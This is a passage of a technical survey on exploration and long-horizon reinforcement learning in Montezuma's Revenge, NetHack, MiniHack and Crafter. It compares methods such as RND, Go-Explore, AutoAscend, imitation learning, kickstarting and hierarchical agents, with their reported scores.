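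Burda and colleagues observed a version of this failure in Montezuma's Revenge. They tested agents with sticky actions, a common setup in which the game repeats the previous action 25% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. An agent given a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so the prediction error never went away. It averaged 400 points, the value of one key and one door, while plain PPO averaged 2,497.

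Their own method, random network distillation (RND), asks for a prediction that has a fixed answer. One network, *f*, has random weights that never change and turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, *f̂*, with adjustable weights θ, trains to produce the same numbers on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

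Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is higher in new places than in familiar ones. Randomness in the next step no longer matters, because the network does not predict it. A television showing static that never repeats could still attract the agent for a long time, since each image would be new to the second network.

RND also required changes to PPO. The agent's expected bonus includes bonuses it could earn after a game over, because a player who dies while trying to reach a secret room loses only time. Expected game points count only up to a game over, since otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat. Burda and colleagues therefore estimated the two values separately, each with its own discount factor. Raising the factor for game points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores, as one would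 expect if rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. Also raising the factor for the bonus made scores worse.

RND averaged 8,152 points after about 2 billion frames and 10,070 after 16 billion, against 4,753 for an average human player. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms but only occasionally finished the level. In a separate test, agents that received the bonus but none of the game's points still found more than half of the rooms. This game suits novelty-seeking unusually well because collecting keys and opening doors leads to new rooms.

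Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long time. Their agents rarely saved two keys for the end, because nothing rewarded saving them. Once the agents had collected the points they could get reliably, they often kept jumping over a moving skull, perhaps because they had rarely experienced such risky moments and so still earned a bonus for them.

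### Go-Explore

In *First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argue that exploration bonuses have two weaknesses. In "detachment", an agent uses up the bonus on the way to a promising area, turns elsewhere, forgets the route and has no bonus left to lead it back. In "derailment", the random actions meant to help the agent explore divert it before it reaches the edge of the area it knows. Their method, Go-Explore, addresses both by first returning the agent to a known place and only then exploring from there.

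Go-Explore keeps an archive of places and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has explored from least.
2. It returns there by loading a saved state of the game.
3. It takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character moves in a consistent direction.
4. It adds every new place to the archive, with the actions that led there. If it has reached a known place with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old entry.

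To judge which states are alike, the program shrinks each screen to a small, coarse greyscale image and treats all screens that give the same image as one place, or "cell". This grouping serves the same purpose as the density model in pseudo-counts. The program trains no neural network at this stage, and it produces a list of button presses that works only if the game responds exactly as before.

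A second stage turns these lists into a policy. PPO starts near the end of a recorded run and trains until it does as well as the recording, then starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. A reward is always close, which removes both the long horizon and the rare reward. The game uses sticky actions throughout this stage, so the agent has to learn to correct mistakes.

When the method had no information about the game beyond the screen and the score, the recorded runs averaged 24,758 points, and the trained policies averaged 43,791 with sticky actions. The best earlier result under the same conditions was 11,618. A variant defined cells by the character's room, position, level and keys, which small hand-written programs read from the screen. Its policies averaged 1,731,645 points, more than the human record of 1.2 million, and might have scored more without the limit of 400,000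 frames per game.

| Method | Average score | Training frames | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 2 billion | none |
| PPO with a next-screen bonus | 400 | 2 billion | none |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | 2 billion | none |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 30 billion | saved states |
| Go-Explore, hand-made cells | 1,731,645 | about 20 billion | saved states, facts about the game |
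| Go-Explore without saved states | 97,728 | 12 billion | facts about the game |
| Average human | 4,753 | | |

Küttler and colleagues object that Go-Explore overfits to Montezuma's Revenge and exploits the determinism of Atari games, which lets it memorize sequences of actions. Ecoffet and colleagues answer that most simulators can save and reload their state, and that the final policies play without reloading. The policies they trained with sticky actions scored higher than the recordings, which shows that sticky actions do not destroy the method's performance.

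The objection is stronger for the search itself. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road. By saving its position after each lucky step, Go-Explore could find a way straight through the traffic that no policy could repeat reliably, and it would discard the longer route over a footbridge.

"First return, then explore" also tests a version of Go-Explore that trains a policy to walk back to each place instead of reloading a saved state, with sticky actions from the start. It averaged 97,728 points, far above every bonus method, so returning before exploring helps even without reloading. However, the paper tests this version only with hand-made cells, and it scored about a twentieth as much as the version that used both hand-made cells and saved states. In early trials, removing sticky actions made the problem much easier.

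Returning to an earlier location also requires that the location still exist in the next game. All versions of Go-Explore learned one fixed set of rooms. Küttler and colleagues argue that the method cannot be used in its current form in NetHack, where every game has a new dungeon, and they used RND as a baseline instead.

### Whether the bonuses helped on other games

Many researchers tuned their methods on Montezuma's Revenge and compared agents that differed in much more than their bonuses. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested every bonus with the same base agent, Rainbow, an improved form of DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames and tuned each bonus for the best performance on Montezuma's Revenge.

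On Montezuma's Revenge, Rainbow with occasional random button presses did poorly, while every more elaborate method reached 2,500 points. The 2016 pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 and matched the newer bonuses. On the other five games that researchers consider hard to explore, such as Venture and Private Eye, the bonuses did no better than random button presses. On games that are easy to explore, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, and RND matched random presses but never beat them. In the longer version of the work, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taiga et al. (2020) suggest that changes in network architecture may explain the recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge better than exploration does.

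The test was somewhat unfair to RND, because it left out the separate value estimates and used a tenth as many frames as Burda and colleagues had. In their experiments, RND raised PPO's score from 0 to 1,859 on Venture and from 105 to 8,666 on Private Eye, but it made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and neither agent scored on Pitfall. Bellemare and colleagues found a similar pattern with a third base agent, A3C, which failed to learn on 15 of 60 Atari games without pseudo-counts and on 10 with them.

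These results suggest that a bonus can help an agent find rewards when it would otherwise find none, but that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the base agent. They give little reason to expect that a method tuned on one game will work on another.

### How people play without familiar objects

People need far less practice than any of these agents, and the experiment by Dubey and colleagues helps explain why. They modelled their platform game on the exploration problem in Montezuma's Revenge, with a single reward at the end, and let each person play only one version. Besides the plain blocks and the full disguise, they tested several versions that each kept players from using one kind of knowledge. All versions in the table have the same layout and shortest route.

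| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects replaced by plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
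| Real objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues disguised | 20 | 40 |

Hiding which things were objects and breaking the rule that things that look alike behave alike slowed players most. Knowing what a particular object means mattered less. Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes. General knowledge about objects and how they behave helps a player decide where to look next, and an exploration bonus tries to supply the same guidance.

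The true slowdown with every clue disguised was probably more than elevenfold, because many people gave up on that version and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Most of the disguises did not slow the RL agent, so they had not simply made the games harder to see.

Visual knowledge does not explain all of the human advantage. At the pace people played the researchers' smaller game, 20 minutes is about 60,000 key presses, far fewer than the RL agent's 4 million on that game. The players still knew about gravity, arrow keys and how games usually work, and people may also learn faster from each attempt. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

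### Work on the game since 2025

Researchers still use Montezuma's Revenge as a test. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards an agent for how much its predictions improve, so static, which is unpredictable, should soon stop earning a bonus. An agent with this bonus began to make progress within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

*TopoExplore* (2026) still uses hand-made help. It reads the level, room, keys and position from the game's memory to form the same kind of cells as Go-Explore, and its developers set its door detector by hand to look for a particular colour.

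A high score in *Montezuma's Revenge* is weak evidence of exploration unless researchers also report how many rooms and levels the agent reached. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a bug in the room with the torch. If a character carrying a key jumps from the rope to the skull's platform, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so an agent can repeat this forever without getting any further. The paper's search method needed a detector to prevent this.

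Language models could supply the knowledge people bring to the game. *TextAtari* (2025) tests language agents on Atari games over 100,000 frames and includes written descriptions of the games' goals and dangers. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines a language model with a planner and an RL agent that learns the individual movements. The test covers only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, with a limit of 500 steps. The developers also chose in advance the five facts the planner tracks: whether the character is at the middle ladder, the left ladder, the right ladder or the right-hand door, and whether it has the key.

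## NetHack: trained agents against hand-written bots

Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game, and it has enough rules to fill a wiki. Researchers have trained agents on it for up to 40 billion steps of play. Yet a bot that followed hand-written rules, with no learning, won the main NetHack contest in 2021.

### What winning takes

In NetHack, the player guides a hero through a dungeon drawn in text characters. To win, the hero has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, more than 50 levels down, climb back up, cross five very hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this an ascension. Küttler and colleagues estimate that it takes experts tens of thousands of turns and can take average winners hundreds of thousands. If the hero dies, the player has to start again at the top.

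The dungeon has branches. A second staircase on one of levels 2 to 4 leads to the Gnomish Mines. The Oracle lives somewhere on levels 5 to 9, and a staircase on the level below her leads up to Sokoban, where the hero solves boulder-pushing puzzles and wins useful equipment. The hero has one of 13 roles. Valkyries and monks fight well from the start, while tourists and healers die easily.

NetHack has over 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster. Many items change appearance between games, so the same kind of potion may be pink in one game and murky in the next. Players identify them from indirect clues, such as the price a shopkeeper asks or what happens when they engrave the floor with an unknown wand.

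Küttler and colleagues illustrate how much a player has to know with Medusa, who lives on an island and guards the stairs down. Water rusts armour and erases scrolls, and a kraken in it can drown the hero. A can of grease protects the armour, waterproofs a bag and keeps the kraken from getting a grip, but if the can is cursed, the grease gets on the hero's hands and the weapon slips out. Medusa's gaze kills at once, so the hero should cover their eyes with a towel or hold up a mirror to her. People usually learn all this from a guide, whereas an agent learning by trial and error would have to reach Medusa many times and die there on most attempts.

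Even with guides, people win few games of NetHack. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) collects 1.5 million games that about 48,000 people played on a public server. Players won about 22,000 of these games, or 1.5%, and the median game lasted 3,766 turns. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports a win rate of about 0.96% on the same server for January 2024.

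### The NetHack Learning Environment

Küttler and colleagues turned the game into a test for RL in 2020 without changing its rules. At each step, their NetHack Learning Environment gives the agent a map of 21 by 79 symbols, numbers such as health, hunger and position, the game's latest message, and the hero's inventory. The agent chooses among 93 actions, 16 for movement and 77 for commands such as eating, kicking, reading and praying. The game runs very fast because it draws only text, and according to Facebook AI's announcement, *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020), agents can play billions of steps in a reasonable time. The environment uses version 3.6.6 of the game, from March 2020. NetHackWiki lists 5.0.0, from May 2026, as the latest.

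The environment has seven tasks: finding the stairs down, reaching them with a pet, eating, collecting gold, raising the score, exploring new parts of the map (the "scout" task) and finding the Oracle. Küttler and colleagues would call the full game solved only when an agent wins ten games in a row, with random characters and in dungeons it has not trained on. The longest human streak they found was 61 wins.

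The baseline agents trained for a billion steps on each task, with actions limited to moving, searching, kicking and eating. Some also received RND, an exploration bonus that had worked well on Montezuma's Revenge.

| Character | Reached the stairs down | The same with RND | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 77% | 91% | 748 |
| Valkyrie | 75% | 91% | 573 |
| Wizard | 80% | 67% | 314 |
| Tourist | 50% | 57% | 11 |

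The agents learned some things that are risky to try, such as kicking in locked doors, which hurts the hero if the kick hits a wall. Monks trained on score reached dungeon level 5.4 on average, and the deepest reached level 11. Only one agent, a valkyrie, found the Oracle, and it did so by luck. As training went on, fewer heroes starved or died in traps, and more died fighting stronger monsters further down.

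Rare reward cannot be the whole explanation, since these agents scored points often enough to improve steadily. RND helped most characters find the stairs, but it raised the monk's score only from 748 to 780 and worsened results on the eating task. Küttler and colleagues suspect that novelty is a weak guide in a game where nearly every state is new.

The agents also needed variety in training. When Küttler and colleagues trained them on a fixed set of dungeons, they did well on those but badly on new ones unless the set contained at least 1,000.

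### Why the score misleads

NetHack gives points for killing monsters, going deeper, collecting gold and learning what items do. Küttler and colleagues used the score as a stand-in for progress because winning was so far out of reach that rewarding only a win would give no signal. The score is a fair guide among human players, and winners on the public server averaged 6.98 million points. But experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low, and the minimum for a win is 12,200 points.

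The score works much less well as a training reward. New monsters appear continually on every level, including the first, so a hero who stays near the entrance can keep earning points at little risk. A hero who goes deeper may be killed by the monsters there, which would end the chance to earn more points. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that the number of points available is unlimited, so an agent that maximized score perfectly would never win. The score also rewards killing monsters early on, which many human players avoid because a more experienced hero attracts more dangerous monsters.

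The scout reward gives credit for each map square the agent sees for the first time. Each level has a limited number of squares, so the agent has to go down to earn more, and the total reward is finite. In principle, pursuing this reward takes the agent through the whole dungeon to the final level, where a fixed bonus could make ascending worthwhile. Other researchers have replaced the reward with a language model's preferences, as in Motif, or trained on the game score but measured success another way. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), for example, trains on score but reports the BALROG benchmark's progression measure, which is derived from human games.

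### The 2021 contest

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) describes a contest on the full game held in 2021 by the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It ran for 144 days, with 483 registered entrants, 631 submissions and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could train an agent or write a program by hand, and entries with and without a neural network had separate prizes. Agents had 113 actions, covering the whole keyboard, and had to play whatever character the game assigned them.

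The organizers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. During development, each entry played 512 games within two hours. In the final phase, the best 15 entrants in each track could submit three versions, each of which played 4,096 games.

No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. The three best entries were hand-written. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network. Players would still call 5,300 only just above beginner level, which ends at 2,000. RL had also improved, with the best neural entry scoring almost five times as much as the 2020 baseline.

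Ranking by median score affected how the entries played. Because each game assigned a random role, the median depended heavily on the weak characters, and several teams protected those by keeping them on the first level. Characters who stay there run out of food, and many of the finalists' characters died after fainting from hunger. Some programs ended their games after reaching a certain score to save evaluation time. Hambro and colleagues concluded that future contests needed a measure closer to real progress.

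### How AutoAscend plays

AutoAscend has two parts. One reads the screen and records everything the hero has seen: the layout of earlier levels, where items and traps lie, which monsters are peaceful, and what the hero is carrying. The other chooses among "strategies", routines that each handle one kind of situation and issue many key presses. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) counts eleven top-level strategies, which share smaller routines.

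A more urgent strategy can interrupt another. If the hero is exploring and a monster appears, the fighting strategy takes over, and if the hero's health then drops too far, emergency healing takes over from fighting. In combat the program scores 34 options and carries out the best one. The options are moving, hitting, shooting or zapping a wand in each of eight directions, waiting, and writing "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that scares off many monsters. For food it has three rules:

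1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none and the hero is hungry, eat rations from the bag.
3. If the hero is fainting, pray, but never within 500 turns of the last prayer.

Each rule puts into code something that an RL agent would have to discover by starving, poisoning itself or angering a god.

According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the bot's overall plan is to stay on the first level until the hero reaches experience level 8 and then go down quickly. It also solves Sokoban's puzzles and can dip a long sword into a fountain to get Excalibur. Its results depend strongly on the hero's role. In the recorded games in *Katakomba* (2023), a collection of benchmarks, its median score ranges from about 2,000 points for human healers to about 12,000 for human barbarians. Half the healers died without getting past the first level, while one in 20 valkyries scored more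 than 30,000.

AutoAscend does not learn, so neither sparse rewards nor credit assignment can hold it back, and its developers supplied the prior knowledge. Hambro and colleagues give three consistent reasons for its lead. Programmers can write long strategies directly into a bot, while agents have to discover them by themselves from rare rewards. Programmers can also include facts from the wiki, which nobody knows a good way to give to agents. Finally, a hand-written program can easily use something it saw thousands of turns ago.

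The contest results cannot separate the effects of these advantages, but two neural entries offer some hints. RAPH, the best neural entry, was a hybrid. Its developers wrote rules for eating, exploring and handling items, and trained a network only for fighting. They cut everything between fights out of training, so the network never had to connect an action with a reward thousands of steps later. KakaoBrain, the second-best neural entry, trained from start to finish with RL, for 10 billion steps per policy on 16 graphics processors. It needed separate policies and hand-designed rewards for five weak roles. With its shorter horizon and partial rules, RAPH beat the other neural entries but finished far behind a bot with rules for everything.

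### A bot that had already won

Hand-written bots had played NetHack long before the contest. On January 25, 2015, a program built on the BotHack framework became the first bot to ascend, or win the game, according to NetHackWiki's *Bot*. Its developer, krajj7, logged each milestone in the *BotHack* repository. In April 2014 the program ran blindly around the first level until it starved. By June it could reach the Oracle, where it usually died because it lacked fighting tactics. By October it could complete the game in debug mode with overpowered equipment. In December it solved Sokoban and often reached the castle deep in the dungeon.

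The last addition before the win was "pudding farming", in which the hero splits a black pudding with an iron weapon and kills the copies for the items they leave. Slightly modified versions of the bot won again in June 2015 as a samurai and a knight. The log includes no win rate, so these wins show that a set of rules can win the game, but not how reliably.

Hambro and colleagues caution that earlier bots often relied on bugs or weaknesses that the game's developers have since removed, and they knew of no bot that had won version 3.6.6. Küttler and colleagues forbid reloading saved games and manipulating the random number generator during tests in the learning environment. The second method is associated with a 2019 bot called SWAGGINZZZ.

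### Learning from recorded games

Agents that cannot discover good play might learn by copying it. *Dungeons and Data* provides two datasets for this. One contains almost 10 billion screens from human games on the public server, but not the keys that players pressed. The other contains 3.5 billion steps from about 110,000 AutoAscend games, with keys and scores. AutoAscend's average score puts it in the top 15% of the human players, but this overstates its skill because many people played only a few games. Among people who had ever scored above beginner level, it is in the top third.

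Hambro and colleagues tried a range of methods on the AutoAscend games. All agents used a similar network, trained for 1.5 billion frames and played random characters. RL from scratch, using a version of PPO that collects games in parallel, scored 868. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, scored 554. Combining the two scored 1,282, while AutoAscend averaged 10,105. Methods that learn from the recorded points without playing scored 160 or less.

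The human recordings helped even less. The researchers first had to guess each key press with a second network, trained on random play that covered only a tiny part of the game. Cloning the guessed keys gave a score of about 5. Adding RL raised it to 884, about the same as RL alone, though training was steadier.

Piterbarg and colleagues suspected that clones did badly because they were trained on AutoAscend's key presses but not the strategies behind them. They changed the bot's code to record which strategy produced each key press, and collected another 3 billion steps. Their network first predicts the strategy, then chooses a key press using a part trained only on that strategy. With this addition, a small network's average score rose from 658 to 931.

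A larger transformer network scored 1,318 without the strategy labels and 1,151 with them. Piterbarg and colleagues explain that the labels help a network that fits the recordings poorly but not one that fits them too closely. Their best agent, the small network with strategy labels and additional RL, reached 1,551, while AutoAscend averaged 8,556 in the same test.

This agent had also learned to stay near the entrance, and reached only level 1.09 on average. The monks that Küttler and colleagues trained in 2020 reached level 5.4 with half the points. The comparison is rough because the characters and actions differed, but it shows that an agent can score higher while descending much less.

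More recordings did not help much either. Between 10 and 100,000 games, the scores of Piterbarg and colleagues' clones flattened out at about 1,000, and they concluded that data alone would not close the gap. They gave every network 48 hours on a single graphics processor, however. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, used far more computing power and increased the size of the network and the amount of data together. They recorded about 55 billion steps of AutoAscend and trained networks with up to 200 million adjustable parameters. The average score rose smoothly with computing power *C*, roughly as

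$$R(C) = \frac{1}{a\,C^{-p} + b}$$

where *a*, *b* and *p* are constants fitted to the results. As *C* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches a ceiling of 1/*b*. On eight Atari games this ceiling was the score of the player they had copied. In NetHack it was well below AutoAscend's. Their best clone, playing human monks, scored 7,784, against 17,274 for AutoAscend in that role.

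Tuyls and colleagues think part of the gap comes from the clones' limited memory. AutoAscend keeps track of what it saw long ago, so a clone that sees only the recent past cannot predict all its choices. The clones' predictions improved considerably as the networks looked further back, up to about 4,096 steps. Giving the networks the inventory, which earlier work had mostly left out, also helped. The bot's skill is a further limit, since AutoAscend never wins.

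### Why fine-tuned agents forget

The natural next step is to improve a good clone with RL. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They started with an earlier clone by Tuyls and colleagues, which scored just over 5,000 when playing as a human monk. Ordinary fine-tuning made the agent worse, and it did not recover.

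The clone had copied AutoAscend's behaviour on many levels, but its small errors added up and it rarely left the first one. Early training data therefore came almost entirely from level 1. Each update changes the whole network, so while the agent adjusted its play on level 1, it lost what it had copied about the levels below. By the time it could reach them reliably, it had to learn them again from scratch.

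The remedy adds a penalty for drifting away from the clone. Let π\* be the clone's policy, π_θ the policy in training, and *D*_KL a measure of how far the second one's action probabilities have moved from the first one's. "Kickstarting" adds

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KS}} = \mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\bigr]$$

to the training objective, which averages the drift over the states *s* that the agent itself visits. The alternative, a form of behavioural cloning, uses the same formula but takes the states from stored recordings. With kickstarting the monk's score rose to more than 10,000, and the agent explored the dungeon in a way more like AutoAscend's. Stored recordings came second. A method that only discourages changes to important parameters did poorly.

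Wołczyk and colleagues then tested the agents on particular levels by starting them where AutoAscend had first arrived. On level 4, both penalties preserved performance. In Sokoban, the agent with kickstarting lost much of its skill because it never reached the puzzles early in training and so never practised them. The agent that kept seeing recordings of Sokoban did better. Solving the puzzles earns no immediate points, so plain RL gave the agent no incentive to keep the skill, even though the equipment there is useful much later.

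The same thing happened in Montezuma's Revenge. Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent only on room 7 and the rooms after it, then let it play from the beginning with RND. While it learned the early rooms, its success rate in room 7 fell sharply and never fully recovered. When training also included stored recordings, the success rate stayed close to its original level.

| Agent playing human monks | Average score |
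|---|---|
| Cloning, 2022 | 1,058 |
| RL from scratch, 2022 | 2,046 |
| Cloning with RL, 2022 | 2,809 |
| Cloning at large scale, 2023 | 7,784 |
| Fine-tuned clone with kickstarting, 2024 | 10,588 |
| AutoAscend | 17,274 |

The penalties also hold an agent back if the clone plays badly. Wołczyk and colleagues tested only the monk, one of AutoAscend's best roles, and measured success mainly by score. Still, their result means that some earlier failures to improve a clone probably had nothing to do with exploration or distant rewards.

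### Training from scratch in 2026

Some of the difficulty came from how researchers had connected agents to the game. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, published in a blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that menus were wholly or partly invisible to most trained agents. An agent could open a menu without noticing, and its next key presses went to the menu instead of moving the hero. Many agents could not see their inventory either. When agents could see both and choose menu entries directly, they solved small test levels that required them to pick the right gem or read which magic ring they wore. On the full game, these changes modestly improved results on the scout measure.

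In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (April 2026), Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues built on this interface and trained agents from scratch for 40 billion steps. In each agent, a controller sets the weights for five rewards, and a second policy acts to maximise the weighted total for 1 to 128 steps before the controller chooses again. The rewards are for uncovering the map (the scout reward), going back up a level, getting better armour, eating and gaining experience. The controller is trained only on the scout reward.

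The two-level agent learned more slowly than plain PPO at first, but overtook it after about 5 billion steps and ended with a higher scout reward. Plain PPO entered the Gnomish Mines in fewer than half its games, probably because it always went down and never returned to look for a staircase it had missed. Giving PPO a reward for going up fixed this, but it still seldom found the Oracle. The two-level agent regularly reached both the Mines and the Oracle, and it found Sokoban about twice as often as the next best agent.

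Two-level agents are meant to help with long horizons because the controller makes fewer decisions and can plan further ahead. Matthews and colleagues tested this by varying the discount factor. Plain PPO improved steadily up to γ = 0.9995, a horizon of about 2,000 steps, so distant rewards do matter in NetHack. Above that it collapsed, probably because its estimates became too noisy. But the controller's discount factor had little effect on the two-level agent, which beat the best PPO agent even when the controller's horizon was only about 100 steps.

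They conclude that the new method's advantage comes from better exploration. The weights on PPO's bonus rewards have to be fixed in advance, but the new method's controller can change them during a game, rewarding food when the hero is hungry and climbing when the way forward is up. Adding more rewards generally improved the new method but worsened an older two-level method that could pick only one reward at a time. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments varied the discount factor and the list of rewards but did not measure exploration itself. The agent learned from scratch, but its rewards still relied on human knowledge that armour, food and the way back up are important.

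BotHack beat NetHack more than once in 2015, although Matthews and colleagues write that only humans have ever done so. Their claim does hold for trained agents. The landmarks they use to compare their own agents, the Mines, the Oracle and Sokoban, all lie within the first ten or so of the dungeon's more than 50 levels.

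## MiniHack and Crafter: small games that test one difficulty at a time

In NetHack, rare rewards, long delays and missing knowledge all hold an agent back at once, so an early death does not show which one caused it. Researchers therefore built smaller games in which they can add one difficulty at a time and see when the agent stops learning.

### MiniHack: pieces of NetHack

*MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) uses a language that NetHack's developers created to describe the game's levels. A designer specifies a map, some monsters and items, and what to leave to chance, and the NetHack engine builds a new level from this description for every episode. A short file can produce a labyrinth with a sleeping minotaur at its centre and a wand of death hidden inside. By default, the agent earns one point for reaching the stairs down and nothing for anything else.

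The simplest tasks test only navigation. In Corridor, the agent has to find the stairs in a set of two, three or five rooms, and the passages between the rooms change every game. In KeyRoom, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the stairs behind it. Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents with IMPALA, a standard RL method that runs games on many processors in parallel. On the navigation tasks they also tried two exploration bonuses, RND and RIDE. RIDE is designed for games whose levels keep changing.

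All three methods solved KeyRoom when the outer room measured 5 by 5 squares, and none solved it at 15 by 15. Samvelyan and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalize to larger spaces. Rare reward is at least as likely an explanation, because both versions have the same rules and vary the positions of the key and door. The larger room only increases the distances, and therefore the number of correct moves needed to earn the first reward.

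Other tasks add obstacles to a level that agents can already solve. In a level with two connected rooms, adding locked doors, adding monsters or replacing the walls with lava each slowed learning, and combining all three stopped it. With four rooms, agents made progress only on the plain version and the one with monsters.

A second group of tasks is about using items, and the agent chooses among 75 actions. In the easiest wand task, the agent starts with a wand of death and has to zap a sleeping monster, which takes three key presses in a row: the zap command, the wand's letter and a direction. An agent pressing keys at random gets all three right about once in 75^3, or 420,000, tries. IMPALA solved this task. In the next version, the agent also has to pick up the wand, walk to the monster and go on to the stairs afterwards, and no run made any progress.

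Lava crossing followed the same pattern. Agents learned to cross a river of lava when they started with a ring or potion of levitation. In the full version, the map contains one of several items that let the agent float over the lava or freeze it, and no agent learned to find and use the item in any run. A person who knows what levitation means would only need to find the item.

Samvelyan and colleagues attribute these failures to too little exploration of combinations of situations and actions, and point out that the leading exploration bonuses reward only new situations. They did not test the bonuses on the item tasks, so it is unclear whether one would have helped.

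The Quest tasks combine several skills. The hardest requires the agent to get through generated mazes, find an item for crossing lava and kill a powerful monster with the wand of death. Language models also struggle with it. According to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, GPT-5 won none of its games when it chose single key presses and 25% when it could call ready-made routines.

Samvelyan and colleagues found that skills can transfer between small tasks. They used a method called PAIRED, in which one program designs levels and two agents play them. The designer is rewarded more when the second agent does much better than the first, so it tends towards levels that can be solved but are still too hard for the first agent. It could place walls, lava, monsters and locked doors in a room of 5 by 5 squares. After training in these rooms, the first agent got better at the two-room level with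 every obstacle, even though it had never seen that level and direct training on it had achieved nothing.

### Crafter's 22 achievements

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) instead uses a single small game, Crafter, with goals of graded difficulty. The game is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player moves around a newly generated world of 64 by 64 squares, sees only the nearby part of it, and has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies. An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps.

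Crafter has 22 achievements, and many depend on earlier ones. To collect a diamond, the player has to gather wood, build a table, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine coal and iron, build a furnace and make an iron pickaxe. Another branch has few requirements, but the player has to plant a sapling and protect it for hundreds of steps before eating the fruit. Collecting a diamond therefore mostly tests how an agent copes with a long chain of requirements, while eating the fruit mostly tests how it copes with a long delay.

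The agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health. Some reward is thus always within reach, but each further step along a chain is rarer. To compare agents, Hafner combines the success rates *s*, in percent, into one score:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

Because of the logarithm, an agent gains more from occasionally unlocking a new achievement than from improving at one it already unlocks often. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds about 13 times as much to the sum as raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95%.

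Hafner gave each agent a million steps. DreamerV2, the best of them, uses its real play to learn a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to each action. It then trains its policy only on play simulated with that model.

| Achievement | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 74.9% | 83.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 4.8% | 21.1% | 59.6% | 100% |
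| Collect stone | 0.2% | 3.0% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Collect coal | 0% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 86% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Collect iron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Collect diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Eat plant | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 8% |
| **Score** | 4.3% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 50.5% |

The agents' success rates fall steeply along the chain. DreamerV2 built a table in 86% of episodes and collected stone in 43%, but made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%. Making the pickaxe requires having wood and stone, being near a table, and choosing the right one of 17 actions. The easiest achievements need no learning. An agent that acted at random woke up from sleep in 94% of episodes, more often than the human experts did.

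The comparison with people puts the agents at a disadvantage because the agents' success rates include their poor early training episodes. The five human experts had read the instructions and could practise for several hours before playing the 100 recorded games. Even so, they unlocked all 22 achievements in only five of those games.

### A language model that read the paper

Hafner's paper contained most of what the agents lacked. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) gave that paper to GPT-4 and let it play without any training in the game. GPT-4 first went through the paper paragraph by paragraph and condensed what was useful for playing into notes. A separate program turned each screen into a short description, such as the distance and direction of the nearest tree.

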